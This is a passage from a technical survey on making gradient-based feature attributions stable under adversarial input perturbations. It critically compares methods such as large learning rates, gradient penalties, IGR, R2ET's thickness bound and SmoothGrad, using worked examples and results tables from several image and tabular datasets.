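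- training uses stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate and has nearly converged to a stable minimum;
- the loss is twice continuously differentiable in both the weights and the inputs;
- $c(x)$ does not fall as the learning rate rises.

The evidence for the third assumption comes from a three-layer network trained on MNIST, where $c(x)$ rose with the learning rate. The same network became more stable well before it converged, so the effect may not depend on the first assumption. The second assumption fails at the creases of a ReLU network.

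Even with all three assumptions, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the chain only gives upper limits. If $c(x) = 1$, the limits are 400 for the low learning rate and 4 for the high one, but the actual values could still be 1 and 3, the reverse of the claimed order. According to the proof, the gap between the limit and the actual value shrinks as the learning rate rises, but it shrinks in this example too, from 399 to 1. In practice the weight-space curvature tends to stay close to $2/\eta$, which makes such a reversal less likely, but the other inequality could still have a large gap.

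The derivation also switches to a squared-error loss for simplicity. For a model with one output, $\lambda_{\max}(G_x)$ is then the squared length of the input gradient. The argument therefore limits the gradient's length but not how fast its direction changes, while the experiments measure how far that direction changes.

### Why shorter gradients are often smoother

Limiting the gradient's length can still reduce curvature, because ripples add a lot to the slopes and little to the output. For example, suppose a model is trained to fit the outputs of the ripple model, $x_1 + x_2 + 0.01\sin(100\,x_1)$, on inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Training minimises the mean squared error plus $\lambda$ times the average squared length of the gradient. To a close approximation, this multiplies the slopes of the plane by $1/(1+12\lambda)$ and the height of the ripple by $1/(1+10{,}000\lambda)$.

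With $\lambda = 0.001$, the plane keeps 98.8 per cent of its slope and the ripple keeps an eleventh of its height. The maximum curvature falls from 100 to about 9. Mehrpanah and colleagues include a penalty of this kind in their comparison and call it explicit curvature regularisation, although it penalises the size of the gradient.

### The comparison on Imagenette

They trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 image transformer from scratch on Imagenette. Sensitivity in the table is the distance between the attribution's directions before and after an attack, on a scale from 0 to 2, averaged over 500 images.

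| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smooth activation before training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activation after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
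| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation perturbs the weights rather than the inputs, in the direction that most increases the loss. For the ResNet, a sensitivity of 0.61 means the attribution turned by about 35 degrees, and 0.10 means about 6 degrees.

Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 made the ResNet about as stable as the gradient penalty did, with nearly the same accuracy. Training with the penalty took about four times as long, because it requires differentiating through an input gradient. Each update with the large learning rate needs only the usual forward and backward pass.

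Changing the activation after training reduced a ResNet's accuracy to 10 per cent, which is chance level with ten classes. Its attributions were perfectly stable, but the predictions they explained were useless, so a sensitivity score needs to be reported with an accuracy score. Training with softplus from the start avoided the collapse in accuracy.

The transformer had less room to improve because its sensitivity started at only 0.11. Its training was unstable with a large learning rate throughout the network, which Mehrpanah and colleagues trace to the final classification layer. They used a rate of 0.01 for that layer and 0.1 for the rest of the network, compared with 0.001 in ordinary training. The smooth activation was GELU, which standard image transformers already use. The ordinary model in the table uses ReLU for comparison, so a typical transformer would start closer to the second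 row.

Part of the improvement may come from a poorly tuned baseline. Ordinary training used a learning rate low enough for all the other methods to work, and raising it increased accuracy by 6 percentage points on both architectures. Someone who already tunes the learning rate for accuracy may have most of the benefit. Sensitivity rose again at the largest learning rates, so the highest possible rate isn't always best.

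The attack used only 10 steps, so it may also have been too weak for the smoother models. The large-learning-rate ResNet had an average sensitivity of 0.10 under attack and 0.15 under random perturbations, but a worst-case search should give a sensitivity at least as high as random perturbations of the same size. Either the random perturbations were larger, or the search missed much worse ones. With ordinary training, the average sensitivity was 0.61 under attack and 0.23 under random perturbations, so the improvement looks much smaller when measured with random perturbations.

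Results on other small datasets are mixed. On CIFAR-10, the large learning rate reduced a ResNet-18's sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.24. Adversarial training reduced it to 0.18 and softplus to 0.08, while the gradient penalty raised it to 0.57. On STL10, which has few labelled images, the large learning rate barely helped a small transformer (from 0.69 to 0.65). Mehrpanah and colleagues haven't tested the method on the full ImageNet dataset or on pretrained transformers. Their theory doesn't cover adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight. The benefit also doesn't carry over reliably to softmax attention weights.

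### Small gaps in a smooth model

A smoother model can have more stable scores without having a more stable ranking. In the ripple model, the gradient penalty reduces the curvature 11-fold. Moving $x_1$ from 0 to $\pi/100$ turns the gradient by about 5 degrees instead of 63, so the change falls from 1.05 to 0.09 on the 0-to-2 scale. This is similar to the best results for the ResNet-50.

The top feature still changes from $x_1$ to $x_2$ at the same point as before, $x_1 = \pi/200$. The penalty shrinks the ripple, but the ripple also puts $x_1$ ahead of $x_2$ at the start. The gap between their scores there falls from 1 to 0.09, in the same proportion as the curvature. Since the distance to a flip depends on the gap divided by the curvature, the two reductions cancel.

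Chen and colleagues' experiments also suggest that reducing curvature is not enough. They compared several smoothing methods under an attack designed to push the top features below the others. The table shows the percentage of the top $k$ features that stayed in the top $k$, with $k = 8$ for the first three datasets, which are tabular, and $k = 50$ for the rest. ADHD contains brain networks with 6,555 features. The models had similar predictive performance.

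| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 |
| Weight decay | 91.7 | 82.4 | 87.7 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 47.6 |
| Softplus | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 42.5 |
| Estimated Hessian norm | 87.1 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 |
| Exact Hessian norm | 89.6 | 81.9 | 77.2 | – | – | – |
| Largest eigenvalue (SSR) | 91.2 | 76.3 | 82.1 | – | – | – |

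Softplus did best on all three tabular datasets but hardly helped on images and made the ADHD model slightly less stable. The estimated Hessian penalty raised overlap by 26 percentage points on MNIST but did slightly worse than ordinary training on every tabular dataset. Error in the finite difference can't fully explain the tabular results, because penalising the exact Hessian also lowered overlap on Bank and COMPAS. Chen and colleagues attribute the uneven results to these methods reducing curvature regardless of the gaps between the features' scores.

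## How can the stability of a ranking be optimised when a ranking has no useful gradient?

Smoothing a model reduces how quickly the gaps between scores can change, regardless of how wide those gaps are. Training the model directly for high top-k overlap would avoid this problem, but gradient descent can't do that because a small change in the scores almost never changes the overlap.

If a perturbation raises only the third score in the earlier example (0.50, 0.48, 0.46, 0.10), the top-2 overlap stays at 1 until that score passes 0.48, then drops to 0.5. The overlap changes only in jumps like this one, so its gradient is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined. The gradient is zero whether the third score is 0.47 or 0.11, although the top-2 set is much closer to changing in the first case. Kendall's correlation has the same problem, because it depends only on the signs of the differences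 between scores.

Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smoother quantity that should improve as the ranking becomes more stable.

### Softening the step

For a pair of features, let $z$ be the gap between their scores after the perturbation. The pair has flipped if $z$ is negative, so the natural loss is a step function that is 1 for a negative gap and 0 otherwise. The table compares this step with four replacements. The last three columns show how fast each loss falls as the gap widens, which is how strongly training pushes the two scores apart. The hinge and the ramp use a margin $u$ of 0.1.

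| Loss | Formula | Push at $z=-0.30$ | Push at $z=0.02$ | Push at $z=0.30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 if $z<0$, else 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{z/0.02})$ | 0.00002 | 9.8 | 0.00002 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,1-z/u)$ | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Ramp | $\min(1,\,\max(0,\,1-z/u))$ | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Raw gap | $-z$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sigmoid has a large gradient near a tie but almost none for a pair that is badly out of order. Chen and colleagues reject it because of this vanishing gradient. A sigmoid ten times as wide avoids the problem, but its gradient is 1.2 near the tie and 0.7 at a gap of 0.30, so it hardly favours pairs that are close to flipping. The ramp also has no gradient for pairs that have already flipped. Chen and colleagues use the ramp to prove a generalisation bound, not to train models.

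The hinge looks like the best choice, since it penalises every pair that is out of order or nearly so and ignores the rest. Chen and colleagues rejected related losses from top-k classification because the bounds behind them require gaps of at most 1, and gradient scores have no upper limit. This objection doesn't apply to a plain hinge on each pair, which stays above the step for gaps of any size. Choosing the margin is a more practical difficulty. A margin of 0.1 is reasonable for scores around 0.5 but would be far too large for Chen and colleagues' MNIST model, whose biggest gradient scores are about 0.01.

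They settled on the raw gap, which needs no margin and always has a gradient. But it rewards widening a gap of 0.30 as much as widening a gap of 0.02.

### Cosine similarity in place of Kendall's correlation

Another option is to replace the whole rank correlation with a smooth measure that tends to rise and fall with it. Wang and Kong propose cosine similarity in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*. In their example, three perturbed versions of an image have attributions at the same $\ell_1$ distance from the original attribution, but their Kendall correlations with the original differ widely. Their cosine similarities reflect those differences.

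Their theorem compares two perturbed attributions, $X$ and $X'$, with an original attribution $Y$ whose scores are random and positive. It assumes that $X$ can become $X'$ through a series of moves, each of which swaps two scores or shrinks one without raising the cosine similarity with $Y$. Under this assumption, the expected Kendall correlation with $Y$ is at least as high for $X$ as for $X'$.

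A swap shows why. Exchanging the scores $x_p$ and $x_q$ doesn't change the length of the vector, so the cosine similarity falls exactly when

$$(x_p - x_q)(y_p - y_q) > 0 ,$$

which means that $X$ and $Y$ agreed on the order of these two features. The swap destroys that agreement and so lowers the Kendall correlation. Features with scores between $x_p$ and $x_q$ can lower it further but never raise it. The result for swaps therefore holds every time, not just on average.

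Shrinking a score has a less predictable effect. It can lower the cosine similarity while moving a feature into its correct place, which raises the Kendall correlation. The proof shows that this happens at most half the time, so the theorem holds only on average.

It is hard to tell whether a suitable series of moves exists for real attributions. Wang and Kong found one at least 80 per cent of the time in simulations with up to 10 features, but even an MNIST image has 784. The theorem also concerns the whole ranking, and two attributions can be very similar overall but have different top features. In the earlier example, the cosine similarity was 0.999 but the top-2 overlap was 0.5.

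Their training method, the integrated gradients regulariser (IGR), adds a penalty to the loss of an existing adversarial training method:

$$\ell(\tilde x, y;\theta) + \lambda\big(1 - \cos(\mathrm{IG}(x), \mathrm{IG}(\tilde x))\big).$$

Adversarial training has already found the perturbed input $\tilde x$ by attacking the prediction. Reusing it saves a second search, but it may not be the input that changes the attribution most. The adversarial loss is still necessary because cosine similarity does not depend on the overall size of the scores, and under integrated gradients their sum determines the model's output.

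Wang and Kong also connect the penalty to the creases in ReLU networks. For a one-layer network with random weights and inputs of low contrast, they derive

$$\cos(\mathrm{IG}(x), \mathrm{IG}(\tilde x)) \approx \frac{P(A \cap B)}{\sqrt{P(A)\,P(B)}},$$

where $A$ is the event that a neuron is active for $x$, and $B$ the event that it is active for $\tilde x$. The right-hand side reaches 1 only if the same neurons are active for both inputs. The inputs then lie in the same linear piece, where the gradient is constant.

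They tested IGR with three adversarial methods: ordinary adversarial training; TRADES, which penalises differences between the outputs for the original and perturbed inputs; and MART, which weights that penalty more heavily when the model's confidence on the original input is low. The table shows the percentage top-k overlap after a 200-step attack on integrated gradients. Chance alone would give about 13 per cent on the first two datasets, where $k = 100$, and about 33 per cent on CIFAR-10, where $k = 1000$.

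| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.2 | 42.8 | 46.7 |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 41.5 | 57.3 | 78.7 |
| Adversarial training | 34.4 | 32.0 | 72.2 |
| Adversarial training + IGR | 33.4 | 53.4 | 73.4 |
| MART | 32.5 | 58.6 | 76.1 |
| MART + IGR | 37.3 | 58.0 | 76.6 |
| TRADES | 36.4 | 57.0 | 78.3 |
| TRADES + Pearson correlation | 52.0 | 79.2 | 71.3 |
| TRADES + IGR | 56.1 | 80.6 | 80.3 |

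IGR combined with TRADES gave the best result on every dataset. Compared with TRADES alone, it gained about 20 percentage points on MNIST and 24 on Fashion-MNIST, but only 2 on CIFAR-10. IGR did not help in every case. In Wang and Kong's own MNIST results, it made ordinary adversarial training slightly worse on both overlap and Kendall correlation, and on Fashion-MNIST it slightly lowered MART's overlap, contrary to their claim that it improves all three methods on both measures. The share of matching neurons hardly rose in those two cases (from 0.40 to 0.43 and from 0.67 to 0.69), which is consistent with their explanation of how the penalty works.

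Their argument against Pearson correlation, an earlier surrogate, is less convincing. They point out that it can swing between −1 and 1 when all the scores are nearly equal, but so can Kendall's correlation. If the scores (1.00, 1.01, 1.02) become (1.02, 1.01, 1.00), both correlations are −1, while cosine similarity is 0.9999 and so misses the change in ranking. The table is better evidence for cosine similarity, which beat Pearson correlation on all three datasets.

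### Thickness: the average gap near an input

Chen and colleagues work directly with the gaps between attribution scores. Their method, R2ET (Robust Ranking Explanation via Thickness), is designed to keep the top $k$ features ranked above the others throughout a neighbourhood of the input.

An early version, by Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, starts from a probability. Draw a perturbed input $x'$ and walk in a straight line from $x$ to $x'$. The thickness of a pair is the share of the walk on which feature $i$ stays ahead of feature $j$, averaged over many draws. A value of 1 means that the pair never flips. But this again counts signs, so it has the same zero gradient as top-k overlap. Chen and colleagues therefore average the gap itself:

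$$\Theta(x, i, j) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\int_0^1 h\big(x(t), i, j\big)\, dt\right], \qquad x(t) = (1-t)\,x + t\,x' .$$

In the loan application, savings leads income by 0.05, and the earlier attack lowers savings by 0.03 and raises income by 0.03. At a fraction $t$ of the way to the attacked input, the gap is $0.05 - 0.06t$. Savings stays ahead for 83 per cent of the way, so the probability version gives 0.83. The average gap is 0.02, which is positive even though income is ahead at the end, so positive thickness doesn't mean that the ranking survives.

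Thickness also depends on the choice of perturbed inputs. Suppose the opposite perturbation, which lowers savings and raises income, is equally likely. The gap then grows on one walk as much as it shrinks on the other, so the thickness is 0.05, the same as the gap at the original input. The effects of symmetric random noise cancel in this way whenever the gap changes at a constant rate, and thickness then contains no information about curvature. The average gap therefore measures vulnerability only if the perturbations come from an attack.

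The ranking thickness of the top $k$ is the average over all pairs of one top feature and one other feature:

$$\Theta(x, k) = \frac{1}{k(n-k)} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{j=k+1}^{n} \Theta(x, i, j),$$

where $n$ is the number of features and the features are numbered in order of their original scores. Pairs within the top $k$ don't count, so training on this quantity does nothing directly to stop the first and second features from changing places. Chen and colleagues mention variants that weight the positions in the list but leave them for future work.

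### A bound that needs no neighbours

Optimising thickness directly would require $2M_1M_2$ backward passes per training example, where $M_1$ is the number of perturbed inputs and $M_2$ is the number of points along each walk. If both are 10, that is 200 passes. To avoid this computation, Chen and colleagues optimise a lower bound that depends only on the original input.

Along a walk in direction $\delta$, the gap is approximately

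$$h(x + t\delta, i, j) \approx h(x,i,j) + t\,\big(H_i(x) - H_j(x)\big)\cdot\delta ,$$

where $H_i$ is the row of the Hessian for feature $i$. The average of $t$ between 0 and 1 is $\tfrac12$, and the worst $\delta$ of length $\epsilon$ points directly against $H_i - H_j$. This leads to

$$\Theta(x,i,j) \;\ge\; h(x,i,j) - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\big\|H_i(x) - H_j(x)\big\| .$$

Suppose the gap is 0.3 and the perturbation budget is 0.1. The table lists the bound and the gap at the end of the worst walk for three values of the curvature difference $\|H_i - H_j\|$.

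| Curvature difference | Lower bound on thickness | Gap at the end of the worst walk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 8 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The pair keeps its order at a difference of 2, and at a difference of 8 even the average gap is negative. In the middle row, the bound is positive but the pair still flips, because thickness averages the gap over the whole walk and the gap is smallest at the end. Under this approximation, the bound rules out a flip only when it is more than half the original gap.

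The inequality is also only approximate, because its proof assumes that the slopes change at a constant rate along the walk. In the ripple model, $x_1 + x_2 + 0.01\sin(100\,x_1)$, the gap between the two features is $\cos(100\,x_1)$. At $x_1 = 0$, this gap is 1 and every entry of the Hessian is zero, so the supposed lower bound is 1 for any budget. But on a walk to $x_1 = \pi/100$, the gap falls from 1 to −1 and averages zero. Replacing the curvature at $x$ with its largest value in the neighbourhood would make the bound valid, but would require the search that Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid.

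### The loss that R2ET minimises

The bound suggests widening the gaps and reducing the curvature at the same time. The final loss has one term for each:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ell(x,y;\theta) \;-\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n} h(x,i,j) \;+\; \lambda_2\,\|H(x)\|\right].$$

Setting $\lambda_1$ to zero leaves an ordinary Hessian penalty, and setting $\lambda_2$ to zero leaves a method that only widens gaps.

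The curvature term is cruder than the one in the bound, which contains only the difference between two rows of the Hessian. A small Hessian norm makes every such difference small, because $\|H_i - H_j\| \le \sqrt2\,\|H\|$. But penalising the norm also discourages curvature that makes two slopes rise and fall together, which cannot change their order.

The double sum is cheap to compute despite the number of pairs. An image with 784 pixels and $k = 50$ has 36,700 pairs, but each top score appears in $n-k$ of them and each other score in $k$, so

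$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n} h(x,i,j) = (n-k)\sum_{i\le k} I_i(x) \;-\; k\sum_{j>k} I_j(x).$$

One backward pass provides all the scores. The Hessian norm comes from the same finite difference as before, which uses two gradients. The gap term reuses one of them, so Chen and colleagues still count only two extra backward passes for the whole method, compared with at least 40 for a worst-case search with 40 steps.

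In the 2022 version, the finite-difference step changes every feature by the same amount, each in the direction that raises the output. For the loan applicant, this increases savings, income and age together. The slopes for savings and income then rise equally, so the step detects curvature but not changes in the gap between the two slopes. In this small model, the penalty would still shrink the product of savings and income that causes the flip. In a larger model, it could reduce harmless curvature and miss the directions that reorder the top features.

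Doubling a model's output improves the gap term without moving the model any further from a flip, because the gaps and the Hessian both double. This effect is limited for Chen and colleagues because they explain class probabilities, which can't exceed 1. Dividing each gap by its curvature difference would remove the problem, but they report that training on this ratio hardly converged. It may have worked when they started from an already trained model. A baseline that appears to use the ratio reached a top-8 overlap of 93.1 per cent on Adult, 100 on Bank and 87.1 on COMPAS, compared with 92.6, 86.2 and 85.1 for the full R2ET loss under the same conditions.

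### Which ranking should the model keep?

The loss depends on which features belong in the top $k$, but no dataset contains a correct ranking. When training from scratch, R2ET uses the model's own ranking from the previous iteration. If savings, income and age scored 0.55, 0.50 and 0.30 in that iteration, the next update is meant to keep savings ahead of the other two.

This requires no prior knowledge, but it can fix in place an ordering that arose by chance. If a feature leads by a tiny margin early in training, the penalty widens that lead, which makes the feature more likely to lead at the next iteration. The final ranking could then be stable partly because the penalty made the model depend more on whichever features happened to be ahead. The attribution can still be faithful, since it describes the model that training produced, but that model may use its inputs differently from one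 trained without the penalty.

Instead of training from scratch, Chen and colleagues can retrain an ordinary trained model for up to 10 epochs, using its existing ranking as the reference. They stop if the ranking or the predictive performance deteriorates too much. For the gap-only version, retraining worked at least as well as training from scratch, reaching 100 per cent overlap on Adult and Bank and 97.8 per cent on COMPAS.

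A further variant, R2ET-mm, concentrates on the features around the cut-off. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Ranking Explanations*, describe it as using the $k$-th feature as an anchor. The method pairs the feature one place above it with the feature one place below, then the features two places away, and so on:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k'} h(x,\, k-i,\, k+i).$$

The main advantage of this is that training no longer rewards wider gaps between the top features and those near the bottom. It also takes less arithmetic, but the full sum already took little compute. The number of pairs $k'$ still matters. On Bank with $k = 8$, the method worked much better with more than four pairs than with four or fewer.

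### Is this adversarial training in disguise?

Chen and colleagues claim that R2ET is equivalent to a min-max problem, which would give it the benefits of worst-case training without the search:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\{\delta_{ij}\}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ell(x,y;\theta) - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n} h(x+\delta_{ij},\, i,\, j)\right].$$

The attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each pair, and all the perturbations share one budget $\epsilon$. The proof adapts an older result on support vector machines. It replaces each score with its linear approximation, $I_i(x+\delta) \approx I_i(x) + H_i(x)\cdot\delta$, and regroups the pairs so that each feature has its own perturbation. Because the budget is shared, the attacker does best by using all of it on one feature, whose contribution depends on the length of its Hessian row, $H_i(x)$.

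A real attack uses one perturbation, which affects every score at full strength. Suppose there are 28 features with $k = 8$, and moving in one direction lowers the scores of all eight top features by 1 per unit of length without affecting the others. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ then lowers each of the $8 \times 20$ gaps by $\epsilon$, so their sum falls by $160\epsilon$. The attacker in the proof can lower the sum by only $20\epsilon$, because it must divide its budget among the eight features.

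Even with the linear approximation, the min-max problem penalises the largest weighted row of the Hessian, while R2ET penalises the norm of the whole matrix. No row can be longer than that norm, so reducing it makes the attacker's task harder. This is a good reason to expect R2ET to help, but it doesn't show that R2ET is equivalent to training against the standard attack.

### How well does it work?

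Chen and colleagues tested R2ET with a ranking attack that minimises the sum of the gaps between the top $k$ features and the rest. The table shows the percentage top-$k$ overlap under this attack for R2ET and three of the earlier baselines. As before, $k$ is 8 for the tabular datasets and 50 for the others. BP, like ADHD, contains brain networks, and it has 3,240 features. The models had similar predictive performance, except that the model trained with the Hessian penalty was about 4 per cent worse on BP.

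| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD | BP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 | 69.4 |
| Softplus | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 42.5 | 68.7 |
| Estimated Hessian norm | 87.1 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 75.0 |
| R2ET, gaps only | 97.5 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 82.8 | 67.3 | 60.7 | 70.9 |
| R2ET-mm, gaps only | 93.5 | 95.8 | 95.3 | 81.6 | 77.7 | 64.2 | 72.4 |
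| R2ET | 92.1 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 71.5 |
| R2ET-mm | 87.8 | 75.1 | 82.1 | 85.3 | 78.0 | 58.8 | 73.8 |

The combined loss helped most clearly on the ADHD dataset. Widening the gaps alone gave 60.7 per cent and the Hessian penalty alone, which reduces curvature, gave 58.2, but combining them gave 71.6. On MNIST, the combined loss raised the result from 59.0 to 85.7 per cent, but the Hessian penalty alone gave 85.2, and the difference between the two wasn't statistically significant.

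On Bank, the full loss did worse than ordinary training (80.4 against 83.0), while the gap-only version preserved all the top features. The curvature term also reduced overlap on Bank in the earlier comparison, possibly because it shrinks the gaps as well as the curvature, as the gradient penalty did in the ripple model. On COMPAS, Softplus, which only requires changing the activation function, beat every version of R2ET.

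R2ET has four versions, and each is the best of the four on at least one dataset, so comparing only the best version with each baseline makes R2ET look better than it is. Chen and colleagues recommend the gap-only versions for data with few features and the full versions for data with many. This rule fits the table fairly well, but they derived it from the same results and haven't tested it on new datasets.

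The tabular results also depend on a lenient choice of $k$. COMPAS has only 16 features, so chance alone would give a 50 per cent overlap in the top 8. With $k = 2$, softplus and even weight decay preserved both top features, while the full R2ET loss scored 79.4 per cent. The perturbations also weren't small, since the 2023 version gives a total budget of 1 on tabular data, which is enough to change a yes-or-no feature from 0 to 1.

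Stability usually carried over to other explanation methods. With integrated gradients, the full loss raised overlap from 82.8 to 90.4 per cent on MNIST and from 56.9 to 65.8 per cent on ADHD. On Adult, it lowered overlap from 71.8 to 54.0 per cent, and ordinary training gave higher overlap than every other training method. The Adult result contradicts Chen and colleagues' statement that R2ET or one of its variants is the most stable under every explanation method.

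### The attack and the baseline both matter

Chen and colleagues also tried an attack that maximises the squared distance between the two attributions. It was often much weaker than the ranking attack. For the ordinary ADHD model, 81.1 per cent of the top features survived it, compared with 45.5 per cent under the ranking attack, so testing only with squared distance would make the model seem fairly stable. For Adult and CIFAR-10, the two attacks had nearly the same effect on ordinary models.

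The order reversed for several models on ROCT, a set of retinal scans. The features ranked here are the 512 neurons in a late layer, scored by how strongly they activate.

| Training | Ranking attack | Squared-distance attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.9 | 77.7 |
| Estimated Hessian norm | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| R2ET, gaps only | 79.4 | 70.9 |
| R2ET-mm, gaps only | 77.3 | 60.2 |
| R2ET | 79.3 | 70.9 |
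| R2ET-mm | 79.1 | 68.3 |

All four versions of R2ET score higher than ordinary training under the ranking attack and lower under the squared-distance attack. If each model is judged by the lower of its two scores, ordinary training beats all four, and the Hessian penalty does best by a wide margin. R2ET optimises the same sum of gaps that the ranking attack is designed to reduce, so it may have become stable mainly against that attack, although it was meant to improve on adversarial training by not depending on any particular attack.

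The experiments don't show whether R2ET is better than adversarial training, because the baseline was a fast variant with a single search step. This variant looked for an input where the gaps were narrow and trained the model to predict the correct label there, but it never penalised changes in the attribution. It did worse than ordinary training on Adult, Bank, MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the 2022 version, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such fast training is unstable and say they left out the stronger methods because of their computing time. A fair comparison would include IG-SUM-NORM or TRADES with IGR.

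### Does thickness predict which rankings survive?

Chen and colleagues examined whether thickness explains these results. For each input, they counted how many steps the ranking attack needed before a lower-ranked feature overtook a top feature. On images and brain networks, where this usually happens immediately, they instead counted the steps until overlap fell below 80 per cent. The table gives the correlation between that count and three other quantities for models trained with R2ET.

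| Dataset | Thickness, attacked inputs | Thickness, Gaussian noise | Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| COMPAS | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| MNIST | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| ADHD | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| BP | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Thickness measured with attacked inputs is by far the best predictor, though its correlation on BP is only 0.50. The reported thickness values are mostly between 0.9 and 1, much too high to be average gaps between scores of this size, so they probably come from the probability version. That version gives the share of the path to an attacked input on which the pairs keep their order. Some of the correlation is therefore built in, because a pair that takes longer to flip under attack keeps its order for more of the path.

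The correlations are much lower under Gaussian noise, which is a more independent test. Chen and colleagues describe these correlations as much higher than those for the Hessian norm, but the Hessian norm does slightly better on BP.

The Hessian norm's correlations with the number of steps are also positive, although greater curvature should reduce that number by making a ranking easier to flip. Inputs with steeper slopes may have both wider gaps and more curvature, whose effects would partly cancel. Curvature is therefore a poor guide to a ranking's stability unless one also knows the gaps.

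Chen and colleagues suggest using thickness to choose between training methods, since the model with the highest top-k overlap on each dataset also had the highest thickness, or tied for it. But measuring thickness with attacked inputs requires running the attack, and after running it, one can compare the overlaps directly.

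## Can a different explanation method give stability without retraining?

R2ET and the methods before it all change the model, but someone explaining a model already in use may only be able to change the explanation method. The usual replacements for the plain gradient are SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over random noise, and integrated gradients, which average them along a path.

### What averaging cancels

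Averaging works best on sharp, local changes. The earlier model with a crease, $2\max(0, x_1) + x_2$, shows this. When $x_1$ moves from 0.001 to −0.001, its gradient score drops from 2 to 0. With noise of spread $\sigma = 0.1$, its SmoothGrad score only drops from 1.008 to 0.992, because SmoothGrad averages gradients over almost the same region for both inputs. In general, if no slope of the model is steeper than $L$, the blurred model's curvature is at most $L/\sigma$, even for a ReLU network.

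The top feature still changes in this example, because the score of $x_2$ is 1 throughout. As with smoothing in training, the gaps can shrink along with the changes.

A fixed baseline helps stabilise integrated gradients, as does the cancelling along the path seen in the ripple model. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the end of the path by $\delta$ but its midpoint by only $\delta/2$, so many of the slopes in the average barely change. However, the method multiplies each average by the feature's distance from the baseline, which the perturbation also changes.

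Chen and colleagues derive a lower bound on ranking thickness for SmoothGrad. With enough samples, it equals the bound for the plain gradient. Their derivation treats the gradient as changing at a constant rate, so it leaves out the irregularities that SmoothGrad is meant to remove.

### Averaging on an untreated model

Chen and colleagues also tested both methods under their ranking attack, with 50 noisy samples for SmoothGrad and 100 steps for integrated gradients. The table gives the top-k overlap as a percentage. The first three result columns are for the ordinary model, and the last is for the plain gradient after training with the full R2ET loss.

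| Dataset | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Gradient, R2ET model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.6 | 94.0 | 71.8 | 92.1 |
| Bank | 83.0 | 90.0 | 88.1 | 80.4 |
| COMPAS | 84.2 | 92.9 | 94.7 | 92.0 |
| MNIST | 59.0 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 85.7 |
| ADHD | 45.5 | 39.0 | 56.9 | 71.6 |
| BP | 69.4 | 59.6 | 60.8 | 71.5 |

Each of the two averaging methods beat the gradient on four datasets and lost to it on two. On BP, both lost by about 9 points. It isn't clear why integrated gradients did so badly on Adult. One possible cause is ties near the cut-off, since a baseline of zero gives a score of 0 to every feature whose value is 0. However, integrated gradients did well on Bank and COMPAS, which also contain many yes-or-no features.

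Chen and colleagues argue that R2ET with the plain gradient usually beats averaging gradients on other models, citing MNIST, where SmoothGrad stays below 70 per cent for most of the baselines. Their comparison omits integrated gradients, which reach 82.8 per cent on the ordinary model, 3 points behind R2ET. On all three tabular datasets, SmoothGrad on the ordinary model beats the full R2ET loss with the plain gradient, although the gap-only version of R2ET does better on Adult and Bank. Retraining has a clear advantage on ADHD.

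The SmoothGrad results for tabular data call for some caution. The noise had a variance of 0.5, or a standard deviation of about 0.7. That is very large for a yes-or-no feature and far above the 10 to 20 per cent of the range that Smilkov and colleagues chose for images, so the scores describe a heavily blurred version of the model. Chen and colleagues also do not make clear whether they designed each attack for the method under test. If they reused perturbations aimed at the plain gradient, the averaging methods would look more stable than they are.

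### Sharing out the output with a temperature

Myana, Jha and Wu propose a newer method, ERIG, in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. It is meant to make the path average itself less sensitive to irregular slopes.

At each small step along the path from the baseline to the input, the model's output changes by some amount $\delta f$. A path method has to divide that amount among the features. Integrated gradients divide it roughly in proportion to the slopes $g_i$. An earlier method called IDGI uses the squared slopes. ERIG uses a softmax of the squared slopes:

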